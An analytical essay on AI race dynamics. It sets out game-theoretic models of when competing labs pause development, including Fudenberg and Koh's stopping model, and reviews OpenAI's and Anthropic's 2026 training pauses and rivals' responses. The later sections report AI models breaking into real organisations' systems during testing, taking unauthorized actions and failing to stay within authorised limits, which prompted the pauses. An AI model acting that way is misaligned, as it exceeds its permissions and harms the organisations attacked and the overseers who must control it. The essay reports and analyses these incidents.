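|---|---|---|
| **Always pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Always race** | 2 | 1 |
| **Pause only if the rival does** | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the rival chooses, the conditional strategy of pausing only if the rival pauses does as well as the better of always racing and always pausing. While the rival races, the company races too, so it gives up nothing by having made the promise. The promise is therefore weak evidence about the company's incentives, because a company that would gain by racing while its rival paused, as in a prisoner's dilemma, could make the same promise.

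If the rival believes the promise, however, it expects racing to lead to a joint race, worth 1, and pausing to lead to a joint pause, worth 3. It then does better by pausing first, even if its own payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, as long as it can't resume in secret. One company's believable conditional promise is therefore enough for a joint pause if the other company is willing to move first.

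If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or both race. Since they are already racing when they make the promises, each waits for the other to pause first, and both carry on. Both chief executives can still truthfully say that they would prefer to stop.

Two companies that copy each other exactly may never pause at the same time, even after one of them stops. Suppose each company does every week what the other did the week before. In the first week, company A pauses while company B races. In the second week, B pauses because A did, but A resumes because B was racing. They keep swapping places in the weeks that follow.

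To avoid this, A has to stay paused long enough to see B's response. If news of a change takes *k* weeks to reach the other company, B learns of A's pause after *k* weeks and stops, and A learns of that after another *k* weeks. A must therefore be prepared to wait 2*k* weeks without knowing whether B has followed. Is the wait worthwhile? Let *q* be the chance that B will follow, and *N* the number of weeks for which both would then be paused. Compared with a continued race, which pays 1 a week, A's result is:

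- if B follows, a loss of 1 a week for *k* weeks and then a gain of 2 a week for *N* weeks, or 2*N* − *k* in total
- if B doesn't follow, a loss of 1 a week for 2*k* weeks, or 2*k* in total

Leaving aside discounting, going first pays when

*q*(2*N* − *k*) > (1 − *q*)2*k*, which simplifies to *q* > 2*k*/(2*N* + *k*).

If news takes two weeks to arrive and the joint pause would last 26 weeks, A should pause first if it sees more than about a 7 per cent chance that B will follow. If news takes four weeks and the joint pause would last only four weeks, the chance must be more than 67 per cent. So a company has more reason to go first when it proposes a long pause that rivals can quickly confirm. These figures assume that A loses no customers or researchers for good while it waits, and that it can't do better by letting B go first. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when news is delayed, each firm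 would prefer to stop second.

Anthropic's new promises can produce the same stand-off. If two companies adopted the same appendix and had equally capable models, neither would have a significant lead, so the first promise would bind neither of them. Under the second, each would have to match the other's safeguards once it had strong evidence that the other could show its risks were contained. If both had invested in safeguards and could prove it, they would have to maintain them. Anthropic hoped that companies would invest in demonstrating their safety to one another, but if neither had started, the appendix wouldn't oblige either to go first.

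### How one exception can lead to another

Exceptions can also spread through an industry. Suppose two leading companies each block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a small newcomer releases a powerful model that blocks only 60 per cent. The first company treats the newcomer as a frontier developer, invokes an exception like OpenAI's and lowers its own figure to 80 per cent. The second company considered the newcomer too small to matter, but it can't ignore a leading competitor, so it lowers its figure to 85 per cent. Each company still blocks more than the rival it responded to, but the share of dangerous requests that gets through has risen from 1 per cent to 20 per cent at the first company and 15 per cent at the second.

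OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, which would at least make such a chain visible. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies already pose, it must explain what it knows about their safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company. These rules slow the process, but each company still decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies its own.

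A fixed minimum would stop the chain, because a company could not go below it whatever its rivals did. Anthropic has set one for part of its work. It promises that, regardless of what other companies do, it will maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For AI that could dramatically accelerate research, it lists measures it will take and expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it can't guarantee a level of safety on its own.

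## July 2026: a model in which stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh dated 31 July 2026, focuses on what happens when a firm stops developing AI and its rival sees this and decides how to respond. The AI race models described so far don't include this situation. Fudenberg co-wrote the 1983 paper on patent races, and the new model combines such a race with a disaster that hurts every firm in it.

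Two identical firms start together and advance at the same fixed speed, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent developing. Either firm can stop at any moment but can never restart, though it goes on selling what it has already built. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's technology advances. The more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard rate is zero.

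### The rule for stopping

Take a firm whose rival has already stopped. It earns a profit of *P* per unit of time, further development raises that profit at the proportional rate *g*, and the hazard rate is *h*. If the firm stops now, it earns *P* forever, which is worth *P*/*r* at a discount rate of *r*. If it carries on for a short time *ε* and then stops, it earns *Pε* in the meantime, survives with probability 1 − *hε*, and from then on earns (1 + *gε*)*P*. Leaving out terms in *ε*², this second plan is worth

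*Pε* + (1 − *rε* − *hε* + *gε*)*P*/*r* = *P*/*r* + (*g* − *h*)*εP*/*r*.

The firm therefore gains by continuing as long as *g* exceeds *h*. If another month of work would raise profit by 5 per cent and carry a 3 per cent chance of disaster, the firm does the work. If the chance of disaster is 6 per cent, it stops.

The stopping rule doesn't depend on the discount rate, so an impatient firm stops at the same point as a patient one. It depends on the proportional gain in profit, not on the profit's size. A firm that already earns a lot may therefore stop sooner, because more progress would add proportionally little to its profit, while in a disaster it would lose everything.

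### How far two firms go

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the rule with a contest for customers. A firm's potential earnings grow at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and it gets a share of them that depends on its lead. If it is *x* units ahead of its rival, its share is

1/(1 + exp(−*wx*)),

where *w* is the weight of rivalry. With a weight of 0, each firm gets half whatever happens. With a weight of 1, a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 per cent.

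The proportional gain from further progress is then 0.3 plus *w* times the rival's share, because a firm can win only the customers it doesn't yet have. For two firms that are level, it is 0.3 + *w*/2. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so at technology level *T* it is 0.2 × exp(0.4*T*). The two are equal when

*T* = 2.5 × ln((0.3 + *w*/2)/0.2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the upper bound on how far the firms push the technology. It is 2.5 ln 4, or 3.47, with a weight of 1, and 2.5 ln 1.5, or 1.01, with no rivalry. The table adds the chance that a disaster happens on the way, calculated from the same formulas.

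| Weight of rivalry | Upper bound | Hazard rate at the bound | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| **0.5** | 2.53 | 0.55 | 58% |
| **1** | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

Two competitors don't race past the bound because each knows that it can end the race by stopping. Suppose both reach the bound and one stops. The other sees this at once and stops too, since by the rule above it no longer gains by carrying on alone. The best a firm could hope for by carrying on is that its rival falls behind, and even that is no longer worth the danger. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each one that stops knows that the rest will follow in turn.

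There is also a lower bound, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start. With a weight of 1, this bound is 1.91. The bound holds because the last firm to stop has a rival at or beyond the start, and in the model a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to develop.

Both bounds are well beyond the point that would be best for the two firms. When they advance side by side, each keeps half the market, so each firm's profit grows at a rate of only 0.3 and the danger outweighs the gain after 1.01. They would stop there together if they could bind themselves to do so. Instead, each continues to 3.47 to try to win more customers, and neither does.

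Another example also supports the point about large profits. In it, each firm chooses how much to produce, and better technology lowers its production costs. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms stop sooner in a larger market. With one set of numbers, the upper bound is 0.59 when the highest price any customer would pay is five times the initial cost, and 0.25 when it is seven times. At nine times, neither firm develops anything.

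### After a rival has stopped

In the model, a firm whose rival has stopped gains by continuing at any point before the upper bound, but at the bound it stops too.

Suppose two firms in the contest, with a rivalry weight of 1, have both reached 1.01, the point at which it would be best for both to stop together. If only one stops, the other continues alone to 2.34, by which time it has 79 per cent of the market. If neither stops, they race to 3.47. At a discount rate of 0.1, one firm's expected payoffs from 1.01 onwards are as follows.

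| At technology level 1.01 | Rival stops | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| **Firm carries on** | 9.3 | 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though carrying on alone means accepting a 41 per cent chance of disaster. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the game changes even though the firms' preferences do not. Past 3.47, a firm gains nothing by continuing after its rival has stopped, and the two are in an assurance game. The preference for a joint pause that Hassabis and Amodei expressed in Davos is consistent with both games, but only in the assurance game would a company stop because its rival had.

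Both firms in the model advance at a fixed speed, so if one stops, the other can continue but can't speed up. It can't hire its rival's researchers or start a larger training run.

In the example, the remaining firm stops sooner than it would have if its rival had kept racing, at 2.34 instead of 3.47, because it already has most of the customers and gains less from further progress. If one firm stops alone at 1.01, the chance of disaster over the whole race therefore falls from 78 to 54 per cent, even though its rival takes full advantage of the stop. But the firm that stops is worse off, with a payoff of 2.0 instead of the 4.5 it could expect from racing on, so no firm would stop alone voluntarily.

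Fudenberg and Koh find that one firm in the contest chooses to stop before the other once the weight of rivalry exceeds about 1.8. With a weight of 2, one firm stops at about 3.9 and the other at about 4.2, both below the upper bound of 4.7. The first firm accepts a smaller market share because its stopping makes the danger end sooner.

Two firms never stop together before the upper bound, because either could gain by staying in a little longer. Fudenberg and Koh's revision of 17 August 2026 adds that both firms are certain to race to the bound if and only if stopping first at any earlier point would give a firm a lower payoff than stopping together at the bound. The contest meets this condition when the weight is 1.

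### When news of a stop is slow

So far, each firm has known immediately when its rival stopped. Now suppose the news arrives after a random monitoring lag. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. A firm that stops first loses customers to a rival that is still advancing, and remains exposed to a disaster that the rival may cause.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for simpler payoffs, in which a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard rate is a constant 1, so if development continues, a disaster comes after one unit of time on average. The discount rate is 0.1. A condition in the paper requires it to exceed 0.25, but the payoffs below don't depend on this. Because the hazard rate is above 0.5, the firms have already passed the upper bound, and with instant news both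 would stop immediately.

Measured in multiples of current profit, a firm's payoff is:

- 1/0.1, or 10, if both firms stop now
- 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or 1.18, if both race forever
- 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25), or 0.74, if it stops and its rival never finds out

If news arrives at rate *n*, with a mean lag of 1/*n*, the payoff from stopping first is a weighted average of 10 and 0.74, with a weight of *n*/(*n* + 1.35) on 10. Stopping first beats racing forever when that weight is above 4.7 per cent, which requires *n* to exceed 1/15.

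If the mean lag is longer than 15 units, racing forever is an equilibrium, because each firm expects its rival to keep racing and, if it stopped alone, the rival would take too long to follow. Disaster is certain in this equilibrium. Racing forever isn't the only equilibrium, though, since two firms that expect each other to stop may still do so.

A lag of 15 units is 15 times the average time to disaster. At that threshold, the chance that the news arrives before the disaster is 1 in 16, and the firm is still willing to take that chance because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. Firms that value the future less need faster news. At a discount rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the longest tolerable lag is 1.5 units. Slow news is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for firms that are very impatient or see much less danger than those in the example.

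Faster news removes the endless race, but a smaller problem remains because each firm would rather stop second than first. With a mean lag of 0.1, the firm that stops first gets 8.9, while a rival that races until the news arrives and then stops gets 9.5. If both stopped at the same time, each would get 10.

Economists call this a war of attrition: both sides lose while neither gives way, but each hopes the other will give way first. The wait is short here. The advantage of giving way second is about 0.6, and each firm loses 7.5 per unit of time while both hold out, so a delay of less than a tenth of a unit would cancel the advantage. Under some further conditions on profit and danger, Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news travels fast enough, the expected distance by which the firms overshoot the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the mean lag.

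### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop once stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival is rational with probability *p* and otherwise "crazy", which means only that it never stops. A real company might behave this way without being irrational, for example if it sincerely believed there was no danger.

Rational firms can stop in two ways, and each requires a different amount of trust. One way is for both to stop at a moment they both expect. The temptation is then to wait for confirmation that the rival has really stopped. With the numbers above and a mean lag of 2, a firm facing a rational rival gets 10 by stopping on time and 5.45 by waiting, since the danger continues while it waits. If the rival is crazy, stopping yields 0.74 and racing 1.18. Stopping on time is the better choice when

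4.55*p* ≥ 0.44(1 − *p*),

so *p* must be at least 8.7 per cent.

The other way is for one firm to stop first and hope that its rival follows. If the rival is rational, the firm gets 3.24 instead of the 1.18 from racing, a gain of only 2.07. If the rival is crazy, the firm loses 0.44, as before. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if *p*, the probability that the rival is rational, is at least 17.4 per cent.

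These two thresholds divide the possible levels of trust into three zones:

- Below 8.7 per cent, no firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain even if both firms are in fact rational.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, rational firms may stop together at once or may race forever, depending on what each expects.
- Above 17.4 per cent, two rational firms can't be sure to race forever, because one of them would then gain by stopping first.

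In the third zone, the probability of an endless race between two rational firms also has an upper limit. If the odds of rationality are defined as *p*/(1 − *p*), the limit is the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. It is 4.4 per cent if a firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not.

The thresholds are low only because they assume a very high hazard rate. If the rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears and firms race forever unless *p* is at least 38 per cent. Trust therefore matters most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. A few public remarks from a rival's chief executive about never slowing down could then end the prospect of a joint stop.

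### When faster news makes things worse

Faster news of a stop makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also reduces the loss from waiting for confirmation, which undermines a joint stop. The table shows the expected payoffs when *p* is 8.3 per cent. The figures for stopping together and for waiting assume that a rational rival stops on time. The figures for stopping first and for racing on assume that a rational rival stops only when it hears that the other firm has.

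| Mean lag | Stop together | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3.3** | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| **1** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **0.5** | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a mean detection lag of 3.3, each firm does better by stopping together with the other than by waiting, so a joint stop can hold. With a lag of 1, each firm would rather wait for the other to stop, and neither is willing to go first, so both race to disaster. With a lag of 0.5, a joint stop still fails, but one firm is willing to stop first, and the other will follow when it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh put the thresholds between these outcomes at detection rates of 0.43 and 1.79, or mean lags of about 2.3 and 0.56.

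Better monitoring can therefore do harm if it isn't good enough, but only in a small range of cases. In the example, faster news first rules out early stopping and later makes it possible again only if *p* is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms with more trust than that lose nothing from faster news. Even when early stopping becomes possible again, it isn't certain. Under the formula, with a lag of 0.5 and a *p* of 8.3 per cent, two rational firms could race forever with a probability of up to 90 per cent, and instant news lowers that limit only to 30 per cent. If *p* is below 4.7 per cent, even instant news doesn't help.

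### How much depends on the assumptions

Of the model's assumptions, the permanence of stopping fits the recent pauses worst. Fudenberg and Koh defend it in their August revision on the grounds that a firm might find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. This is reasonable for a company that closes its research division, but a company that halts training for two weeks keeps its staff and its chips. Its rival can't count on a lasting lead, so it gains less by carrying on than a firm in the model does. The rival also has to consider what the paused company will do when it returns. If firms can restart, the upper bound no longer holds, because the threat of resuming could support either a longer race or an earlier joint stop. Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, covers slowdowns that firms can reverse.

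The model also treats the two firms as equals until one stops, but real companies are usually unequal. In the contest with a weight of 1, progress is worth much more to the firm that is behind. When the gap is one unit, the follower's proportional gain is 1.03, compared with 0.57 for the leader. Catching up might also be safe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest thinking of the disaster as something that happens when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold. If so, a follower that advances only as far as a stopped leader runs no new risk, because the leader has already survived that level. The follower would then have good reason to catch up, however dangerous it had become to advance the frontier.

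The model also assumes that everyone knows the hazard rate. Suppose instead that one firm believes the rate is half its true value. If its rival stops at 3.47, that firm continues alone to about 4.40, which adds a 60 per cent chance of disaster at the true rate. A modest disagreement about the danger is therefore enough to overturn the result that both firms stop at the bound, even if neither is irrational.

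A firm might continue for just as long without making any mistake if the danger depends on how many firms are developing. If each active firm contributes half of the hazard, then when one stops, the race becomes safer for the other, which also continues to about 4.40. Fudenberg and Koh suspected this effect in their July version, writing that stopping first "might embolden one's competitors to race for longer". The effect seems relevant to AI companies, since any of them could have an accident.

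The result that a lone stop shortens the race also assumes that a firm's proportional gain from further progress doesn't rise as its rival falls behind. This is plausible if the gain comes from winning customers, because a firm with 79 per cent of the market has few left to win. It is less plausible if the leader can use its own AI to speed up its research, or if a large enough lead would bring lasting control of the whole industry. In either case, the last part of the race could be worth more than the first, and a firm whose rival had stopped might go on for longer than if the rival had continued.

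The model also leaves out the cost of development. An AI company that stops can save billions of dollars a year, so real firms may have more reason to stop than the rule suggests.

Finally, the danger comes only from development and ends when development does. But thieves could steal a finished model, or a customer could misuse it years later. If a permanent hazard remains after both firms have stopped, a firm values its profit at *P*/(*r* + *h*) instead of *P*/*r*. Further development raises *P* but also raises *h*, and the firm carries on as long as

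*g* > *h*′/(*r* + *h*),

where *h*′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing. What stops the race is now the growth of the danger and not its level. Fudenberg and Koh describe the consequence as having "nothing left to lose": firms that already live with a severe risk have little future profit to protect, so they go further. In the contest, the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, the growth rate of the hazard. With no rivalry, *g* is 0.3 and the bound is still 1.01. With a rivalry weight of 1, two level firms have a *g* of 0.8, and there is no point at which they would stop.

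## July to October 2026: OpenAI's pauses and what its competitors did

In the summer of 2026, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attacked real organisations' computer systems during testing. OpenAI then stopped parts of its frontier work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the company's first pause in AI development over safety. The pauses were therefore the first real test of how competitors respond when a leading company pauses, but a weak one, because they were short and partial, and rivals heard about some of them only afterwards.

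### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI explained its first round of pauses on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and added details on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had stopped three things for different lengths of time:

- Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited and more secure form of this work fairly quickly.
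- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.
- Until 28 August, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which was meant for future versions of a model called Astra.

OpenAI also slowed the release of the current version of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported this on 7 August and quoted a White House official saying that OpenAI had told the government about the delay. Astra had no public release date, so outsiders can't work out how much time OpenAI lost.

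After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved and then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It lifted this pause on 1 October, at most eleven days after it began. On paper, the pause was broader than the summer one, which had left much of OpenAI's training running. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release doesn't by itself slow the training of the next model.

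### What carried on

OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in either of its statements on the summer pauses. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, as Forlini reported. OpenAI's researchers also kept using its existing models to help develop new ones. By mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the typical researcher used AI agents every day and consumed computing that OpenAI valued at more than $600 a day.

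On 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. The run OpenAI had held back was for later versions, so the release didn't depend on it. Someone who judged OpenAI's pace only by its releases would have missed the weeks it had just spent holding back.

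The September stop in training OpenAI's best models didn't halt its product launches either. On 29 September, two days before lifting the stop, OpenAI unveiled a set of agents called Dots. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) described Dots as an answer to a popular new agent from Meta.

OpenAI said its new security measures placed a great burden on its frontier research, but gave no total. Part of that burden outlasts the pauses, because OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring systems need about 20 per cent as much computing as the work they monitor. If both had to share a fixed amount of computing, the monitored work would shrink by about 17 per cent. A research programme that slowed down by that much would lose about two months in a year, far more than OpenAI lost to the two-week pause. The real loss is smaller, because only part of OpenAI's computing is monitored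 this way. Still, a rival could gain more by skipping such monitoring than by anything it did during the pause.

### When rivals found out

OpenAI didn't publish the dates of the two-week pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. If he meant the same pause, it was over by 13 August, five days before OpenAI announced its length.

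A competitor that heard Altman's remark knew that OpenAI had stopped some training, but not which training or for how long. From 7 August it also knew that Astra would be late. The hold on the largest run was not public until 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later but didn't announce the restart until 1 September, so rivals may have believed in the last few days of August that the run was still on hold. In September OpenAI disclosed its pause sooner, around the 25th, but lifted it about six days later.

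Rivals also had to guess at the reason for the August pauses. Siegler listed some cynical explanations that were going around: the leading companies might want to shut out competitors, might want to cut spending before going public, or might have run out of computing power. A rival that believed they were short of computing power would have seen an ordinary weakness to exploit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes of pace a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

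With so little notice, a competitor could hardly have bought and installed more chips in time. It could have moved computing power it already had, skipped a test or brought forward the release of a nearly finished model. The delay to Astra gave it the best opening for an early release, with almost four weeks, from 7 August to 3 September, to win customers before OpenAI's new model arrived.

### What the competitors did

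The table lists the main moves by OpenAI's four largest American competitors, with the state of OpenAI's own work at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Competitor's conduct | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **9 July** | Meta opens a public preview of its model Muse Spark 1.1 | No pause yet |
| **Late July to August** | Anthropic pauses some testing and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Two-week pause, then largest run on hold |
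| **Early August** | Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues against slowing American releases | Some training stopped |
| **12 August** | xAI releases Grok 4.6, and later Grok 4.7 | Largest run on hold, Astra delayed |
| **1 September** | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | Largest run restarted four days earlier |
| **2 September** | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3 | Astra one day from release |
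| **8 September** | Meta launches its Muse agent after a delay it puts down to safety and security | Astra released |
| **15 September** | Zuckerberg rejects calls for an industry-wide slowdown | Some small experimental runs possibly still on hold |
| **22 September** | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | New incident two days earlier, stop not yet public |
| **30 September** | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first | Second stop in force until the next day |

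No public evidence shows that any of these companies sped up because OpenAI had paused. No executive has said so, no leaked memo has shown it, and no company has tied a hiring or computing decision to the pauses. A statement like Altman's promise to "pull up some releases" after DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 would count as evidence if it were about OpenAI's pauses.

Anthropic can't have released Opus 5.5 in response to OpenAI's September stop, because it released the model before OpenAI made the stop public. Any of the August and early September releases could in principle have come out sooner because of Astra's delay, but showing that would require knowing the date the company had originally planned.

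### Anthropic

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, paused some of its own work in the same weeks, although it had a lot to gain from OpenAI's pause. It explained this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of the same kind. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and simulated settings in which a model trains. Most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause, but some environments were still paused until they had a manual check or better monitoring.

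Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause as news weeks after it had begun. Unless OpenAI had learned of the pause privately, it couldn't have taken advantage of it.

OpenAI influenced Anthropic through its account of the July incident rather than through its pause. The account prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems, reported them on 30 July, and paused. It didn't say that it had paused because OpenAI had. A company has more reason to pause alongside a rival when both face the same danger.

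Some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", the letter in which employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. Both companies had endorsed it. Nolan quotes Roon, a popular commentator on AI, who wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter but wished the companies had acted before losing control of their models. The letter may have made pausing more respectable, but both companies attributed their pauses to the incidents, and OpenAI also cited Astra's abilities.

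Nolan also saw a commercial motive. The two companies seemed to her to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. If she's right, competition can push companies towards a pause as well as against one, at least while pauses are short enough that few customers leave.

Anthropic still kept releasing models. It released Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its pause, but had presumably done most of that model's training before the summer's incidents. A company can pause part of the training of future models and still release a finished one. The releases of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 aren't evidence that Anthropic moved faster than it had planned.

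Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Also in April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

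Meta released its first Muse Spark model on 8 April (Fortune, 2026), within days of the start of Anthropic's effort. The timing is weak evidence that Meta was taking advantage of that effort, because Meta can't have developed a model in a few days and there is no sign that it knew what Anthropic was doing. The August and September releases need the same caution, even though rivals knew more about OpenAI's pause.

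### Did Meta speed up?

The boldest claim about a competitor was a PYMNTS headline from the week of OpenAI's August announcement, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. "Floors the gas" could describe a company that was already moving fast or one that sped up when its rival stopped.

Meta was already competing hard before OpenAI paused anything. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said at a staff meeting in early July that the company was training a model code-named Watermelon with about ten times as much computing as it had used for Muse Spark. The article also reports that Meta had moved about 7,000 employees into AI teams in May and had spent the past year offering researchers at rival companies nine-figure sums. When Meta opened the preview of Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, Zuckerberg promised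 "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Weiss (2026).

Meta seems to have sped up, judging by release dates alone. The first Muse Spark and version 1.1 came out 92 days apart, while versions 1.1 and 1.3 were only 55 days apart. But in early July Wang had already promised an update soon, with a stronger coding model to follow "pretty soon". Version 1.3, which Meta said was much better at coding, fits that plan. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) gave a different competitive reason for the release: Meta was trying to keep up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all made major announcements that week. The time between updates is also a poor measure of pace, since one update may be much bigger than another.

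Meta's spending plan is a better check on whether it sped up. In early July, Paul and Rozen reported in *Zuckerberg says AI agent tech is developing more slowly than expected* that Meta's projected spending on AI infrastructure for the year was up to $145 billion. In October, Forlini gave the same figure for Meta's planned capital spending on computing. If Meta had tried to get ahead during OpenAI's pause by spending more, the figure might have risen. But Meta could also have sped up by using its existing chips differently.

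Meta's launch of Muse, an agent that books flights, answers email and does other tasks for its user, suggests that Meta did not rush while OpenAI was paused. In Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, Zuckerberg says that Meta had a "quite good" version a few months before the launch on 8 September, but that he held it back to get privacy and security right. If so, Meta kept a saleable product off the market throughout OpenAI's summer pauses, although a company trying to take advantage of them would have launched it.

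But the only evidence for this is Zuckerberg's word, and he had told staff in early July that agents had not advanced as fast as he had expected. The product may not have been ready. Wang insisted that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry, not just Meta. Either way, a delay to a consumer product doesn't show how fast Meta was training its next model.

Zuckerberg's views are easier to establish than Meta's pace. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* quotes an essay from early August in which he argued that any policy that delayed American models by even a month could seriously damage American leadership. On 15 September, days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg wrote that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely. According to *Mark Zuckerberg critica apelos para desacelerar desenvolvimento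 da IA* (2026), he expected laboratories to do this because customers won't use agents that don't do what they ask and because companies face liability for the harm their models cause.

Both reasons are weaker than Zuckerberg suggested. As Askell and colleagues argued in 2019, customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its means. Zuckerberg's example is a privacy and security problem in a consumer product, the kind of problem that customers' preferences guard against best.

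He also wrote that Meta had committed to using the great majority of its computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, and that other laboratories could do the same. If Meta keeps this commitment, it has less computing power to move into a training run when a rival pauses. But outsiders can't check how Meta divides its computing power, and a company that spends as much as Meta could train a very large model with the rest.

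Meta had not agreed to hold back, so none of this makes it a defector. Zuckerberg's rivals also knew his position, because he told NBC News that he saw no need for coordination across the industry (*Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat*, 2026).

In October, Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and Zuckerberg said they had reached the frontier. Forlini made a stronger version of the claim, writing that if Meta refused to join a slowdown, there could effectively be no slowdown, because a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link. One entrepreneur told her that Meta had caught up much faster than he expected, "like overnight".

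His surprise reflects his expectations more than Meta's schedule. If Muse Wonder is the model that Meta called Watermelon, its training began before OpenAI's first pause. The weakest-link argument also depends on whether Meta is at the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, the most advanced firm determines the danger, so a slowdown by the leaders still reduces the risk as long as a firm that refuses to join is behind. Once that firm reaches the frontier, it can increase the danger alone.

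What would show that Meta sped up because of OpenAI's pause? Several kinds of evidence would help:

- a schedule for Watermelon or Muse Spark 1.3 from before 30 July, with a later date than the one Meta met
- a decision to use computing power for training that Meta had meant for something else
- a safety test that it dropped or shortened in August
- job offers to the OpenAI researchers whose runs were on hold, beyond its usual recruiting

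Each would also need some link to the pause, such as a message from a manager giving it as the reason. The second kind of evidence is especially worth looking for because The Decoder also relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was building a business to sell its excess computing power to other companies. Spare computing power gives a company a way to speed up that it wouldn't have if it were already using everything.

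### Google and xAI

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's second stop was in force but only about five days after OpenAI had announced it. No company can train a new generation of models in that time, although it could bring forward an announcement. Google also restricted access to Argon at first, which would not obviously help it take customers from a paused competitor.

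Google had a motive to catch up. In August, Siegler thought Google had fallen behind again after a period near the front. But it had this motive before OpenAI paused, and nothing indicates that the pause changed its plans.

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five days after the news of Astra's delay and 13 days after Altman's remark about pausing training appeared. It had enough time to bring forward the release of a finished model, but no evidence has emerged that it did. Musk was among those who reportedly supported the idea of pacing in September, and his company went on releasing models. As in 2023, his support for a collective slowdown placed no restriction on his own company.

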